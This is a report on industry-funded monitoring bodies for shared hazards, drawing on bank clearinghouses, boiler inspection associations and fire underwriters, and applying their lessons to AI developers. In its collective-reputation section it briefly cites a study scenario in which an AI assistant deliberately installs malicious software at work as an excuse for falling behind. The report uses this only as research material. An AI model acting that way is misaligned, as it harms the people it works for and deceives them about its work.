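# Industry-Funded Monitoring Bodies for Shared Hazards, and Their Use for AI Safety

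## Why competing firms pay for a common monitor

An industry-funded monitoring body is an organisation that competing firms jointly fund to check how each of them handles a danger. American banks, owners of steam boilers, nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers have all paid for such bodies, and several recent plans would have the companies that build the most capable AI models do the same. Some monitoring bodies only measure and report, while others write safety rules, send inspectors and impose sanctions. A firm that breaks the rules can lose money, insurance cover, a certificate or sometimes the right to trade.

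Firms set up these bodies against shared hazards, which are dangers that one firm creates and whose harm falls partly on its competitors and the public. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, investors marked down the shares of electric utilities as a group, although only one company had run the plant. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect them all. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes the institute's first chairman on their position: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

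### The five-firm example

A small example shows why rivals might pay for such a body. Five firms run the same hazardous process. Each can take a precaution that costs $4 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. An accident costs the firm that has it $100 million and each of the other four $50 million.

A firm that considers only its own losses will not take the precaution, because it would pay 4 to reduce its expected loss by 2 (100 times 0.02). But the precaution would also reduce the expected loss of each of the other four firms by 1 (50 times 0.02), so the five together would gain 6 for the 4 spent. If all five take the precaution, each pays 4, gains 2 from its own care and 4 from its rivals' care, and ends up 2 ahead. If each decides alone, none takes the precaution and they all miss out on that gain.

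All of this depends on the 50. Why should a firm that had no accident lose money over one?

### Collective reputation

The damage is sometimes physical, but often it comes through outsiders' opinions. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) traced this effect to how much outsiders can observe. If they could observe every member of a group perfectly, they would judge each on its own record, and the group's reputation would not matter. If they could observe nothing of what any single member did, no member would have a reason to protect the group's reputation. Collective reputation arises between these extremes, where outsiders know a member's record only imperfectly and use the group's record to fill the gaps. Tirole wrote mainly about corruption, and in his model one period of bad conduct can damage a group's reputation for members who join long afterwards, while a short crackdown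 does not restore it. He presents this asymmetry as an example, not a general theorem. If it also holds for industries, a good reputation is much easier to keep than to regain.

Lawmakers also have reason to treat firms alike because one policy for a whole industry is easier to run. Barnett and King cite Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste dumps. The government could not establish which companies had filled the dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee. Insurers also grouped firms together. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, some underwriters became reluctant to cover any operation that involved chemicals, including those that posed no danger to the public.

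Barnett and King also measured the effect by tracking how far the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations strayed from their expected values in the five days after each of 92 accidents at other companies between 1980 and 2000. They excluded Bhopal itself as too extreme. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, the drop was about 1.1%. From 1990, when the industry's own safety programme was running, it was negligible.

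These losses are small, and the spillover to rivals is weaker than the example assumes. Over the whole period, the firm at fault lost about 1.4% after an accident of average severity, and a rival in the same line of business lost roughly 0.15%, a ratio of about a tenth rather than a half. With only five firms of similar size, the precaution stops paying for the group once a rival's loss falls below 25. At a tenth, joint action would be worthwhile only with at least eleven rivals, and the chemical industry had hundreds. For joint action to be worthwhile in an industry with a handful of firms, the spillover must be stronger or the firms must fear a much larger accident. Barnett and King suspect that fear of larger accidents motivated chemical firms more than the modest losses they measured.

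Another theoretical objection comes from Evans and Guinnane (2005), who ask in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation* why a customer who can see which group a producer belongs to should care about failures in a different group. In their model, she cares if the two groups have the same costs of achieving quality, because poor quality in one is then evidence about the other, but not if their costs are unrelated. They conclude that a shared reputation is a fairly weak reason to impose common rules, since even similar groups might settle on good quality without them. By the same reasoning, an accident at one firm hurts another to the extent that outsiders believe the two are fundamentally alike.

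Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, probably meet that condition in the eyes of most people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, and in the extreme cause a new "AI winter", a long collapse of activity and trust in the field. The direct evidence is more limited. In the second experiment of *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 684 people read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. The misconduct lowered opinions of AIs in general when the assistant was a named AI, but did not lower opinions of humans in general when it was a named human. This is a clear spillover between AI systems in a written scenario, but the experiment did not test whether customers would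 leave one developer over another's accident, or whether lawmakers would punish both.

### Making the promise stick

If the five firms only promise each other to take the precaution, a firm that secretly skips it saves 4 a year and loses the 2 that its own precaution was worth to it, for a net gain of 2.

Firms can keep their promises despite this temptation to cheat, even without a formal body. Seabright (1993), in *Managing Local Commons*, sets out the conditions for cooperation among people who share a pasture or a fishery, and the same conditions apply to firms. The threatened punishment must outweigh the gain from cheating, the others must be willing to carry it out, everyone must expect to keep dealing with each other, and they must be able to see what the others do. If the five firms could see each other's precautions, the threat "if you stop, we all stop" would be enough. A firm that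 cheated would gain 2 this year and lose 2 in every later year, so any firm that values next year's money at more than half of this year's would keep its promise.

But firms can't easily see what precautions a rival takes inside its plant. If only one breach in twenty is discovered, a firm that discounts the future by more than 5% a year does better by cheating. The punishment is also crude, because honest firms lose their 2 as well.

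A monitoring body improves on this by raising the chance of detection and directing the penalty at the firm that cheats. If its inspectors catch a breach 25% of the time, the penalty must be at least 8 to deter cheating, because a quarter of 8 equals the 2 that a firm gains by cheating. If detection falls to 10%, the necessary penalty rises to 20. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether firms will vote to fund an inspector who may fine them.

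Capture is the process by which a rule-maker or inspector comes to serve the firms it oversees and neglects the people it ought to protect. For example, an inspector who depends on the firms for next year's contract may look less hard for violations. With the figures above, if the chance of detection falls to 10% while the penalty stays at 8, the expected loss from cheating is 0.8 against a gain of 2, and compliance collapses even though the rules haven't changed.

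*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing companies that run AI models for customers, and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier the weakest. Several of the safeguards it considers need a trusted outside party to verify a company's claims, and a voluntary pledge does not provide one. The low rating follows partly from defining self-regulation as having no independent certifier. According to the paper, an industry consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could score better. Such a consortium would be a monitoring body as this report uses the term.

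### Free-riding

If the body charges each member a fee of 0.5 to cover its budget, each member keeps 1.5 of its original 2. A firm that stays out pays no fee and takes no precaution, but still enjoys the safety the other four provide, which is worth 4 to it. Economists call this free-riding. Staying out leaves the firm 2.5 better off than joining.

| Firms in the body | Each member nets | Each outsider nets |
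|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | – |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 2 |

All five firms will therefore join only if something compels them or membership carries a private benefit worth more than 2.5. The same gap undermines the penalty, because a member facing a fine of 8 is better off resigning.

In the table's example, a body that has lost one firm can still hold together, though with little margin. Each of the four remaining firms knows that if it leaves, the other three will be losing money and will probably give up. Staying yields 0.5 and a collapse yields nothing. Chemical firms may have behaved in a similar way. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* followed them over ten years and found a pattern that fits better with firms staying in a trade-association programme to keep a generally useful institution alive than with their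 staying for a members-only benefit. Barnett and King's share-price data also fit poorly with a members-only benefit, since members of the industry's programme were no better shielded than non-members when another company had an accident.

Governments can close the gap by making outsiders worse off. In the nineteenth century, German credit cooperatives, small banks owned by their members, formed rival associations. The mainly urban association complained that failures among the rural cooperatives damaged its own reputation. Some groups already required audits of their members, but the urban association campaigned for a law that would bind every cooperative. The law passed in 1889 and required an audit every two years, in most cases by a private auditing association. It left open how strict the audits would be, and Evans and Guinnane note that the complaints continued because each side still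 thought the other's standards were too low.

The threat of stricter regulation can persuade polluters to fund a common monitor as effectively as an order to do so. *Antitrust and the Commons* (Yandle, 1998) describes an association on the Tar and Pamlico rivers in North Carolina, where nutrient pollution had killed fish. From 1989, those who discharged waste directly into the rivers could either join the association and pay according to how much they released, or stay out and face stricter federal standards. The association hired consultants to inspect every member's plant. Its members were public sewage works, which do not compete for customers, so they had less reason than most firms to resent helping each other.

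Antitrust law may also treat an association that can fine or exclude competitors as a cartel, because it resembles one. In the early 1940s, an association of sardine boats in Monterey, California, limited the number of vessels at work. When a canner hired an outsider, the association withdrew some of its boats from that canner. The outsider sued and won, and the fishery later came close to ruin. Yandle takes this as a reason for antitrust authorities to leave such groups alone, but the association also negotiated the price of fish, so the case was not only about conservation. A body that a public agency sponsors or supervises faces less legal risk, which is one reason firms sometimes ask for government involvement.

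### The public's share of the loss

So far the example has counted only the firms' losses. Suppose that an accident also costs people outside the industry 500, and that a second precaution, which costs 10, cuts the chance of an accident by another 2 percentage points. The precaution is worth 16 to society as a whole (0.02 times the sum of the firms' 300 and the public's 500), which is more than it costs. But it is worth only 6 to the five firms together, so a body whose rules the firms write will reject it.

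Such a body can be honest, well funded and strict, and still enforce only the first precaution. This is not quite capture, since the body never served the public in the first place. Evans and Guinnane's auditor likewise sets standards to maximize the producers' total profit. That does no harm in their model, because they assume producers can charge each customer the full value of what she buys, so profit and social benefit coincide. The two differ when an accident injures a bystander, who is not a customer. The five firms would adopt the second precaution if the law made them pay at least 200 of the public's 500, although spreading such payments across the industry can make each firm less careful.

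There are reasons to give firms some part in the rule-making, though Adam Smith's remark that when people of one trade meet "the conversation ends in a conspiracy against the public" suggests keeping them out altogether. Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch, who led the urban German cooperatives, wanted the associations to run their own audits, partly because he thought state inspection would be a poor substitute and would drive out self-inspection. Firms also know things about their own plants that officials do not. On the Tar and Pamlico, the state set the limit on nutrients and the members of an association worked out how to meet it. Yandle reports that the association expected to solve the pollution problem for $11.7 million, against $50–100 million under the traditional rules. The second precaution in the example fails when firms choose the target, but it is much less worrying for them to choose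 the cheapest way to reach a target that someone else has set.

### Five questions for every case

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* names clear and impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules, among the marks of programmes that work. The example adds money, penalties and the public interest. Together they give five questions to ask of any monitoring body:

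1. Who pays? A voluntary fee invites free-riding, and whoever controls the budget can starve the inspectors.
2. Who writes the rules? Firms will adopt the precaution that is worth 6 to them for a cost of 4, and turn down the one that costs 10.
3. Who chooses the inspectors? An inspector whom a firm can replace has a reason to find less.
4. What does a rule-breaker lose? The loss, multiplied by the chance of detection, has to exceed what cheating gains, and resignation must not be a way out.
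5. Who oversees the body? Unless someone outside the industry can change its rules or overturn its decisions, the 500 that falls on the public has no place in its calculations.

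## Bank clearinghouses in the United States, 1853–1914

A bank promises to repay its depositors on demand but lends out most of their money, so even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once. Depositors in the nineteenth-century United States often could not tell sound banks from weak ones, so in a panic they rushed to withdraw their money from all of them. The country had no central bank to lend to solvent banks during a run. New York's banks founded a clearinghouse in 1853 to save the labour of carrying money across town, and over the following decades it also became their monitor and emergency lender. By 1914, banks in more than 200 cities had founded clearinghouses.

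Depositors had better information before the Civil War, when Americans paid largely with notes issued by private banks and newspapers printed the discounts at which brokers traded them. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) explains why cheques ended this. A cheque is a claim on one person's account at one bank, and nobody writes enough of them for brokers to make a market. *The Development of Opacity in U.S. Banking* (Gorton, 2013) argues that losing this information was useful, because private bank money works efficiently only when no market is constantly repricing it. Without market prices, however, somebody has to examine the banks.

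### Netting cheques between rivals

Hoag (2016), in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*, illustrates a clearinghouse's daily work with two banks. Customers of Bank A write cheques for $100 that end up at Bank B, and customers of Bank B write cheques for $300 that end up at Bank A. Without a clearinghouse, a porter carries $100 from Bank A to Bank B and $300 from Bank B to Bank A. With one, clerks offset the two sums and Bank B pays Bank A $200. In New York the clerks exchanged the day's cheques in about ten minutes, and the banks settled their balances by three in the afternoon.

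This exposed each member to the failure of any other. If a bank failed after the exchange but before the settlement, the loss could fall on a member that had never accepted one of its cheques. Members therefore had good reason to keep weak banks out and to monitor each other.

Clearinghouses could also punish members, because a bank outside the clearinghouse had to collect its cheques by hand or find a member willing to clear for it. If a bank left under suspicion, depositors inferred that it was in trouble. Gorton and Tallman quote a 1903 account according to which withdrawing after a bad examination was "essentially the same thing as to close its doors." A firm in the five-firm example could escape a fine by resigning, but resigning would have hurt a bank more than paying the fine.

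### Rules and examinations

A bank applying to join a clearinghouse paid a fee, certified its capital and let its books be inspected (Jaremski 2017, *The (Dis)Advantages of Clearinghouses Before the Fed*). After joining, it often had to hold more capital and larger reserves than state law required. The New York clearinghouse set a reserve requirement of 25%. Each of its members also sent the manager a weekly statement of its average loans, coin, legal tender, circulating notes and deposits, for publication. State law already required similar statements from the city's banks, but the clearinghouse could check the figures against its own records.

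In Chicago and St Louis, the clearinghouse examiner arrived without notice and could demand any book or paper. He counted the cash, listed the overdue loans and the directors' own debts, and checked whether the bank valued its bonds above the market price. If the bank ignored his recommendations, the clearinghouse association could suspend or expel it. An assistant examiner in Minneapolis claimed in 1908 that this system caught problems government inspectors missed, such as a firm borrowing from several banks at once when each loan looked safe on its own. He had an interest in defending the system, but his claim is plausible because federal and state inspectors each covered only some of the banks.

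The examiners reported to the members, not to the public. When rumours spread about the Tradesmen's National Bank in New York in November 1881, the clearinghouse committee examined it and told the newspapers that the bank was "entirely sound and its capital unimpaired." Five days later, the committee recorded in its private minutes that the bank had weak assets and had made imprudent loans to its own officers, and warned that disaster would surely follow without reform. The public announcement stopped the alarm, but depositors who relied on it did not know about the warning. Both statements may have been true, because a badly run bank can still have its capital intact.

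Member banks owned the clearinghouse and paid its costs, and it made no profit. Committees of bank officers wrote the rules, chose the examiners and decided the penalties. No government agency supervised this work, although government inspectors visited many of the same banks and sometimes cooperated with the committees.

### What members did in a panic

In each of the five panics between 1873 and 1907, the New York Clearing House stopped publishing individual banks' figures and gave only the total for all members. In 1873 it did this from 22 September to 8 December. If depositors had been able to identify the weakest bank, they would have run on it, and then on the next weakest.

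The clearinghouse also issued loan certificates, which members could use instead of cash to settle with one another. In Hoag's example, Bank B owes $200. It could deposit about $267 worth of loans or securities with a committee of bankers, borrow $200 in certificates (usually 75% of the collateral's value) and hand them to Bank A, keeping its cash available for its depositors. Bank A had to accept the certificates, and earned 6 or 7% annual interest from Bank B while it held them. If Bank B failed and its collateral fell short, the surviving members shared the loss in proportion to their capital.

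The association suspended Chemical National for three months for refusing to accept certificates. In 1893 a member that used certificates for anything except settlement faced a $100 fine for each offence and could lose its membership.

In 1907 the New York Clearing House issued $101 million of certificates against $151.7 million of collateral. About $108 million of the collateral was bills owed to the banks, and the rest was securities. The clearing house's president said the following year that no money had been lost on nine issues totalling $260 million. In the three most severe panics certificates were not enough, and banks also suspended cash payments to depositors. This was illegal, but the authorities did not enforce the law. People who needed currency had to buy it with cheques drawn on the banks, at a premium that reached 5%.

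| Panic | Members beforehand | Certificates issued from | Cash payments suspended | Failures counted by Gorton and Tallman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 60 | 20 September | 22 September | 0 |
| 1884 | 63 | 15 May | No | 2 |
| 1890 | 64 | 12 November | No | 1 |
| 1893 | 64 | 21 June | 3 August | 0 |
| 1907 | 53 | 26 October | 26 October | 2 |

This tally somewhat understates member failures. It omits the National Bank of the Commonwealth, a member that went into receivership as the 1873 panic began, and a bank that liquidated in 1907–08 but repaid its creditors in full. Even counting both, few members failed.

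The examinations helped the committee decide which banks to rescue. In May 1884 it judged that Marine National's assets were too poor to justify help, and the bank stayed shut. Metropolitan National could not pay the $575,000 it owed at the clearinghouse, but the examiners thought its assets good enough to lend against, and it reopened the next day. Its deposits still fell from $7.4 million to $1.7 million in two weeks, and it wound itself up in November, after the panic had passed.

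### The case for calling it a regulator

Gorton (1985), in *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States*, argued that in a panic the clearinghouse turned its members into something like a single firm that produced deposit insurance. Depositors have less reason to run on one bank if all the banks back it. Gorton and Mullineaux (1987), in *The Joint Production of Confidence*, extended the argument to ordinary times. They argued that clearinghouses in effect regulated banks by monitoring them and controlling their managers, and that this kept a dollar on deposit worth a dollar in coin. In a panic, the clearinghouse increased its control and added loan certificates to share the risk. Joint liability also gave inspectors a strong reason to be thorough, because members would bear the losses from any problems they missed.

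The argument explains why banks would accept the rules, but it doesn't establish that the rules made banking safer. Jaremski tested whether they did, using annual data on 7,202 banks in seven states from 1880 to 1910. Of the 1,010 banks in cities that had a clearinghouse, 56% were members. Over the period, 35% of those members closed, compared with 55% of the non-members in the same cities. He then compared banks before and after a clearinghouse opened in their city, controlling for local population and each bank's balance sheet. A clearinghouse lowered a member's chance of closing in a given year by about 1 percentage point and raised a non-member's by 3.2 points.

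If the 56% of banks that were members became 1 point less likely to close and the non-members became 3.2 points more likely, the average bank became about 0.8 points more likely to close. Depositors as a whole may still have gained, because this average counts small and large banks equally, and about four in five non-members were state-chartered banks, which tended to be small. Jaremski also counts some mergers and name changes as closures. Even with these caveats, it is difficult to conclude from his results that clearinghouses protected whole cities.

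Jaremski's explanation is that a clearinghouse drew its city into the national network of deposits between banks. Non-members increased their deposits at other banks by an amount equal to 1.4% of their assets, perhaps because they believed the clearinghouse would protect everyone. When a panic froze those deposits, only members could borrow certificates. The increase in deposits is visible in the data, but the mistaken belief is Jaremski's inference.

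Members may also have taken more risk. Jaremski (2015), in *Clearinghouses as credit regulators before the fed?*, used the balance sheets of all national (federally chartered) banks from 1865 to 1914. After a clearinghouse opened, banks held less cash relative to their assets and lent more. They failed less often in panics but more often at other times. He suggests that clearinghouses delayed failures until they could no longer spread, as happened with Metropolitan National. Moral hazard, in which banks take less care because others will share their losses, would produce a similar pattern. The study did not separate members from non-members, so it can't establish whether members took more risk.

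### The trust companies in 1907

The Panic of 1907 began at banks connected with a few speculators, and the clearinghouse acted quickly at those banks. On the night of 17 October, its committee examined the Mercantile National Bank, declared it solvent and arranged loans. In return, it demanded that every director resign.

The trouble then moved to the trust companies, which competed with banks for deposits but did not belong to the New York Clearing House. Jaremski attributes their absence to the Clearing House's high reserve requirement. Gorton and Tallman stress that trust companies' depositors wrote fewer cheques, so the companies needed clearing less and didn't apply when the Clearing House offered them membership in 1903. The two explanations are compatible, because an institution that gains little from clearing will not hold costly reserves to get it.

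On 21 October the clearinghouse refused a request to help the Knickerbocker Trust Company, mainly because the company was not a member. Oliver Sprague and Elmus Wicker, two leading historians of these panics, regard this as a serious error. But the banker J.P. Morgan also declined to help a day later, and the *New York Times* reported that losses had reduced the company's capital, so the clearinghouse may have had a better reason to refuse than the company's lack of membership.

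The run then spread to the Trust Company of America, where a state examiner had found that the suspect loans were either not on its books or sound. Its depositors withdrew $13 million in one day and another $9 million on 24 October. The Treasury placed $35 million in New York, mostly to support trust companies, and Morgan, several large banks and other trust companies also lent money. The runs subsided only after 4 November, when the trust companies had put together $25 million for those in difficulty.

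By then the clearinghouse's members had suspended cash payments, and they did not resume them until 4 January 1908. Banks that had met the reserve rule and passed their examinations spent ten weeks rationing cash because of a panic that was most severe at institutions they had no power to inspect. No one can know whether an early rescue of the Knickerbocker would have prevented this. Research by Moen and Tallman, which Jaremski summarises, suggests that depositors ran on the trust companies as much because they expected no help as because help was actually missing.

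Stricter standards would not have solved the problem, because strict standards were part of what kept the trust companies out. Automatic rescue would have been little better, because the trust companies would have had the members' insurance without bearing the members' costs, like the free rider in the five-firm example. The remaining options were compulsory membership, which American law later imposed on securities dealers, or a public lender that could lend to a wider range of institutions.

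### Whose interest it served

Even in rescuing its own members, the clearinghouse was less united than a single firm would be. Moen and Tallman (2013), in *Close but not a Central Bank*, examined the daily minutes of the New York loan committees for all five panics. Some large banks borrowed loan certificates heavily and others borrowed none, probably according to their own needs. A central bank would have pushed strong banks to borrow certificates too, to release more cash into the market. The members pooled their reserves in 1873, apparently with success, but never did so again. Moen and Tallman think the stronger banks were unwilling to subsidise the weaker ones. Their evidence is more favourable to the clearinghouse in the two milder panics of 1884 and 1890.

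According to Hoag's figures, 11 of the 64 New York clearinghouse members increased their lending during the panic of 1893 and the other 53 reduced theirs, so total lending fell by about a tenth. It might have fallen further without the certificates. The clearinghouse was also slow to respond, because the panic began in the interior and, according to Jaremski, New York authorized no certificates until its own members began to suffer.

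Suspension of payments is the clearest example of members' interests being put ahead of the public's. Moen and Tallman note that individual depositors bore most of the burden, since the big New York banks kept sending cash to their client banks in the interior. Some economists still defend suspension as a reasonable way to stop a drain of cash that would have closed sound banks, which would also have hurt depositors.

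There is less evidence that the clearinghouse worked as a cartel. Clearinghouses occasionally refused new, smaller banks, and high capital requirements can keep out competitors as well as bad risks. But in 1903 the New York clearinghouse invited its most important rivals to join, and Jaremski found that banks that joined new clearinghouses were not noticeably safer or riskier than those that stayed out.

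### Why the Federal Reserve took over

The clearinghouse could not create cash. It could only help its members economize on what they already had, and in 1907 the premium on currency lasted until after large shipments of gold arrived from abroad. In 1913 Congress created the Federal Reserve, which could lend in ordinary times as well as in panics. It also cleared cheques and held its members' reserves, so they depended less on deposits at one another.

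Jaremski gives most weight to the range of banks covered by the Federal Reserve Act, which compelled every national bank to join the system and encouraged state banks and trust companies to do the same. He argues that emergency relief alone would not have required a central bank, because the clearinghouses and a 1908 emergency currency law could probably have supplied enough. Timberlake, in *Clearing House Currency*, opposes the whole direction of the reform. He prefers the clearinghouses' private currency to the Federal Reserve's and blames much of the period's instability on misguided government regulation.

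Only national banks had to join the Federal Reserve, however. In 1929 about 35% of state and national banks were members, and the rest still relied on deposits at other banks for cash. When the Depression came, country banks withdrew those deposits from the big city banks just when the city banks needed them most.

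## Boiler inspection associations and fire underwriters' laboratories

Clearinghouse banks paid for examiners because one member's failure could cost the others money. Steam boiler owners and fire insurers had a more direct reason to pay for inspection, since an explosion could destroy the owner's mill and a fire could leave the insurer with a large claim. They had little to gain from a lenient inspector. But they had reason to prevent only their own losses, and an exploding factory boiler could kill people whose deaths cost the owner almost nothing.

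Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch and seldom burst. In the nineteenth century, British manufacturers ran boilers above 30 pounds, often without understanding the equipment. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes bricks placed on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Recorded explosions rose from 104 in the 1840s, with 209 deaths, to 483 in the 1860s, with 710 deaths. Better records and more boilers account for some of that increase.

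### The Manchester mill owners

William Fairbairn, an engineer who often gave evidence at inquests, spent 1854 trying to interest manufacturers in a joint inspection service. By January 1855, 271 of the 635 steam users invited had enrolled in what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* lists cotton manufacturers, metal founders, sawmills and builders among the members. Firms within 35 miles of the city could join for £2 and then paid 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. Inspectors regularly examined boilers and engines, sent the owner a written report and kept a copy, but owners did not have to follow their advice. Fairbairn wanted to reduce explosions and also to remove "any pretence for Government inspection."

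At first the association refused to insure the boilers it inspected, because its committee feared that insurance would make owners careless. Many owners wanted cover anyway, and from 1859 rival companies sold it together with inspection. In 1864 the association gave way and accepted financial liability if an inspected boiler exploded, so a missed fault could now cost it money.

Insurers gained more from inspecting boilers with larger policies. In 1895 James Bryce, president of the Board of Trade, told Parliament that he estimated about one British boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871 (Hansard). The figure is rough because he had no reliable count of boilers. Owners often bought a nominal £100 of cover to get a cheap inspection, and at Bryce's rate the expected claim on such a policy was one shilling a year. An inspector's visit cost more than that, and some insurers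 didn't send one. *Steam Boilers*, an 1880 newspaper report on Papers Past, describes an insured boiler in Halifax that exploded after more than four years without an internal examination. The Manchester association's chief engineer, who was competing with the insurers, had publicised the case.

Bryce's rate also helps explain why most owners stayed out of the association. An explosion at Batley, shortly before Parliament took up the subject again in 1881, killed 16 people and did £3,000 of damage. An owner who stood to lose £3,000 at odds of one in 2,000 would lose an average of 30 shillings a year, which is what the association charged. If inspection had prevented every explosion, he would still only have broken even. The association also offered advice on using steam economically, which may have persuaded some owners to join.

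The 16 deaths barely affect this calculation, because injured workers and bereaved families had little chance of winning damages. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion." The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 improved the workers' position somewhat.

### Did inspection prevent explosions?

An inspector can find a corroded plate, but he can't watch how the attendant uses the safety valve for the rest of the year. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, Marten, chief engineer to an inspection company, sorted 1,046 explosions by cause, including many on ships and railways. He warned that many of the recorded causes were probably wrong, and he could not assign any cause to 397 of the explosions. The other 649 break down as follows.

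| Cause | Explosions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wear, corrosion, deteriorated plates or rivets | 145 | 22% |
| Excess pressure, from wedged safety valves or other carelessness | 137 | 21% |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 | 19% |
| Collapse of internal tubes, generally too weak | 119 | 18% |
| Too little water, scale on the plates, or bad setting | 114 | 18% |
| Lightning, fire or gas | 9 | 1% |

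Worn plates, bad construction and weak tubes make up 60% of the total, and a competent inspector had a fair chance of finding them. Most of the rest depended on how people ran the boiler between inspections. Bryce, following a parliamentary committee of 1871, cited explosions that inspection could not prevent as a reason not to make it compulsory. Judging by Marten's figures, inspection needed a supplement. The trade unions held roughly this view, and from 1875 they campaigned for the government to examine and certify boiler attendants. They claimed that employers resisted because certified men would expect higher wages.

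Bartrip says that the private inspectors' safety records were good, but he gives no explosion rate for inspected boilers to compare with the rate for uninspected ones. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated in 1870 that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the 100,000 to 200,000 boilers in use. If inspection had made no difference, the inspected boilers would have had up to ten explosions a year, enough for a careful count to reveal a large effect of inspection within a few years. A single association's record is much less informative, because one with 2,000 boilers would average one explosion a year at the national rate and would have none in more than a third of years by chance alone.

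A lower rate would still not have proved that inspection worked. A witness told the parliamentary committee that the firms paying for inspection had safety-conscious managers who kept their boilers in good order anyway. This self-selection would make inspected boilers look safer even if the inspectors did nothing. Accounting for it would require comparing the same boilers before and after their owners joined, much as Jaremski did with banks and clearinghouses.

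British inspectors also had little power over an owner who ignored them. The chairman of National Boiler testified that his company could not condemn a dangerous boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of defective boilers that owners kept running after the company stopped insuring them, sometimes with disastrous consequences. Other clients would not stop production for an internal examination, so the company either cancelled their policies or inspected only the outside of the boiler.

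Explosions became less common, falling from 52 in 1878 to 38 in 1885 while the use of steam grew. But even flawless inspection of a fifth of all boilers would have prevented at most a fifth of the explosions, assuming those boilers were initially as safe as average. Meanwhile, manufacturers had replaced wrought iron with steel and begun to drill and rivet plates by machine. Bartrip lists private inspection as one of several possible causes and does not try to separate their effects.

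### Two ways to give inspectors more power

In 1864 Fairbairn offered to have his association inspect boilers for the government in return for an annual grant and a fee per visit. Officials let the offer lapse. In 1866 Robert Rawlinson, a civil engineer whom the government had sent to investigate a collapsed mill, recommended compulsory inspection by private bodies under official supervision. The Home Secretary liked the idea, but the government did not act on it.

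When three members of Parliament proposed a state inspection system in 1869, the private inspection companies lobbied against it. The chairman of the committee that rejected compulsory inspection in 1871 also sat on the Manchester association's committee. The committee recommended that the owner of a burst boiler should have to prove that he was not at fault, which Bartrip thinks would have brought the inspection companies more business. Parliament did not enact that rule either. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided for official inquiries after explosions, but not for boiler inspections or the certification of attendants. The Manchester association had drafted the bill, according to the Science Museum Group, and the association's president sponsored it in Parliament. Bartrip concludes that the association almost certainly delayed government intervention, though officials who did not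 want the job also contributed to the delay.

German states accepted the kind of arrangement Rawlinson had recommended. Steam users in Mannheim founded the first German inspection association in 1866, after a brewery boiler exploded there. In the 1870s Prussia, which already required owners to have boilers inspected, exempted members of approved associations from visits by state officials. Around 1900 it also gave the associations' engineers responsibility for most non-members' boilers. Today's TÜV companies, which inspect lifts, cars and much else, developed from these associations.

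A Prussian owner could choose his association, but his boiler had to be inspected. If he resigned, a state official would inspect it instead, and he could lose his permission to operate if he ran it illegally. Owners in Manchester had been able to refuse with little consequence because they could leave their association and go without inspection. Where every boiler was inspected, German explosion figures for members and non-members can only be used to compare private inspectors with officials, not to measure the value of inspection itself.

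In the United States, more of the pressure to inspect boilers came from insurers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company received its charter in 1866, a year after boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than a thousand people. Its engineers examined a boiler's shell, fittings and safety valves before the company would insure it, then reinspected it regularly. Boiler insurers typically spent more of the premium on inspection than on claims, so the policy was largely an inspection contract with a guarantee attached. American nuclear insurers later also combined insurance with inspection.

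An owner who rejected Hartford's advice could lose his insurance, which mattered if a lender or business partner required it. Where no state law required inspection, he could still run the boiler without insurance. Comparing Hartford's explosion rate with the national one would exaggerate the company's success even more than in Britain, because its engineers turned away boilers they thought unsafe, which were then counted among those it did not insure.

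### Insurers at the fire

Besides inspecting, fire insurers put out fires themselves. For most of the eighteenth century, each London insurer had its own brigade. According to Anderson, in *The Development of Municipal Fire Departments in the United States*, brigades also fought fires in buildings that other companies insured and charged a fee later. This made commercial sense because a fire in an uninsured house could reach the insured one next door. Carlson (2005), in *The Economics of Fire Protection*, disputes the popular story that brigades let a house burn if it lacked their company's badge, and traces the story through museum guides, walking tours and fire service websites.

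Five of the companies merged their brigades in 1825, and most of the others joined them in 1833. Each company contributed 2 to 3% of its premiums. The joint brigade in effect served the whole city, so uninsured owners got the service free. Anderson supposes that a third of London's property was insured and that the brigade cost 3% of premiums. A tax on all property would then cost each owner the equivalent of only 1%, which would save policyholders 2% of premiums and make uninsured owners contribute.

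In 1861 a fire in Tooley Street destroyed property worth £3 million. Every witness before Parliament, including the insurers, said that the insurers' fire brigade was inadequate for the city. The insurers gladly handed it over to public control in 1866, even though they had to keep contributing £35 for every £1 million they insured. Anderson and Carlson agree that the insurers' funding model created poor incentives, and their agreement is more persuasive because both are sympathetic to private provision.

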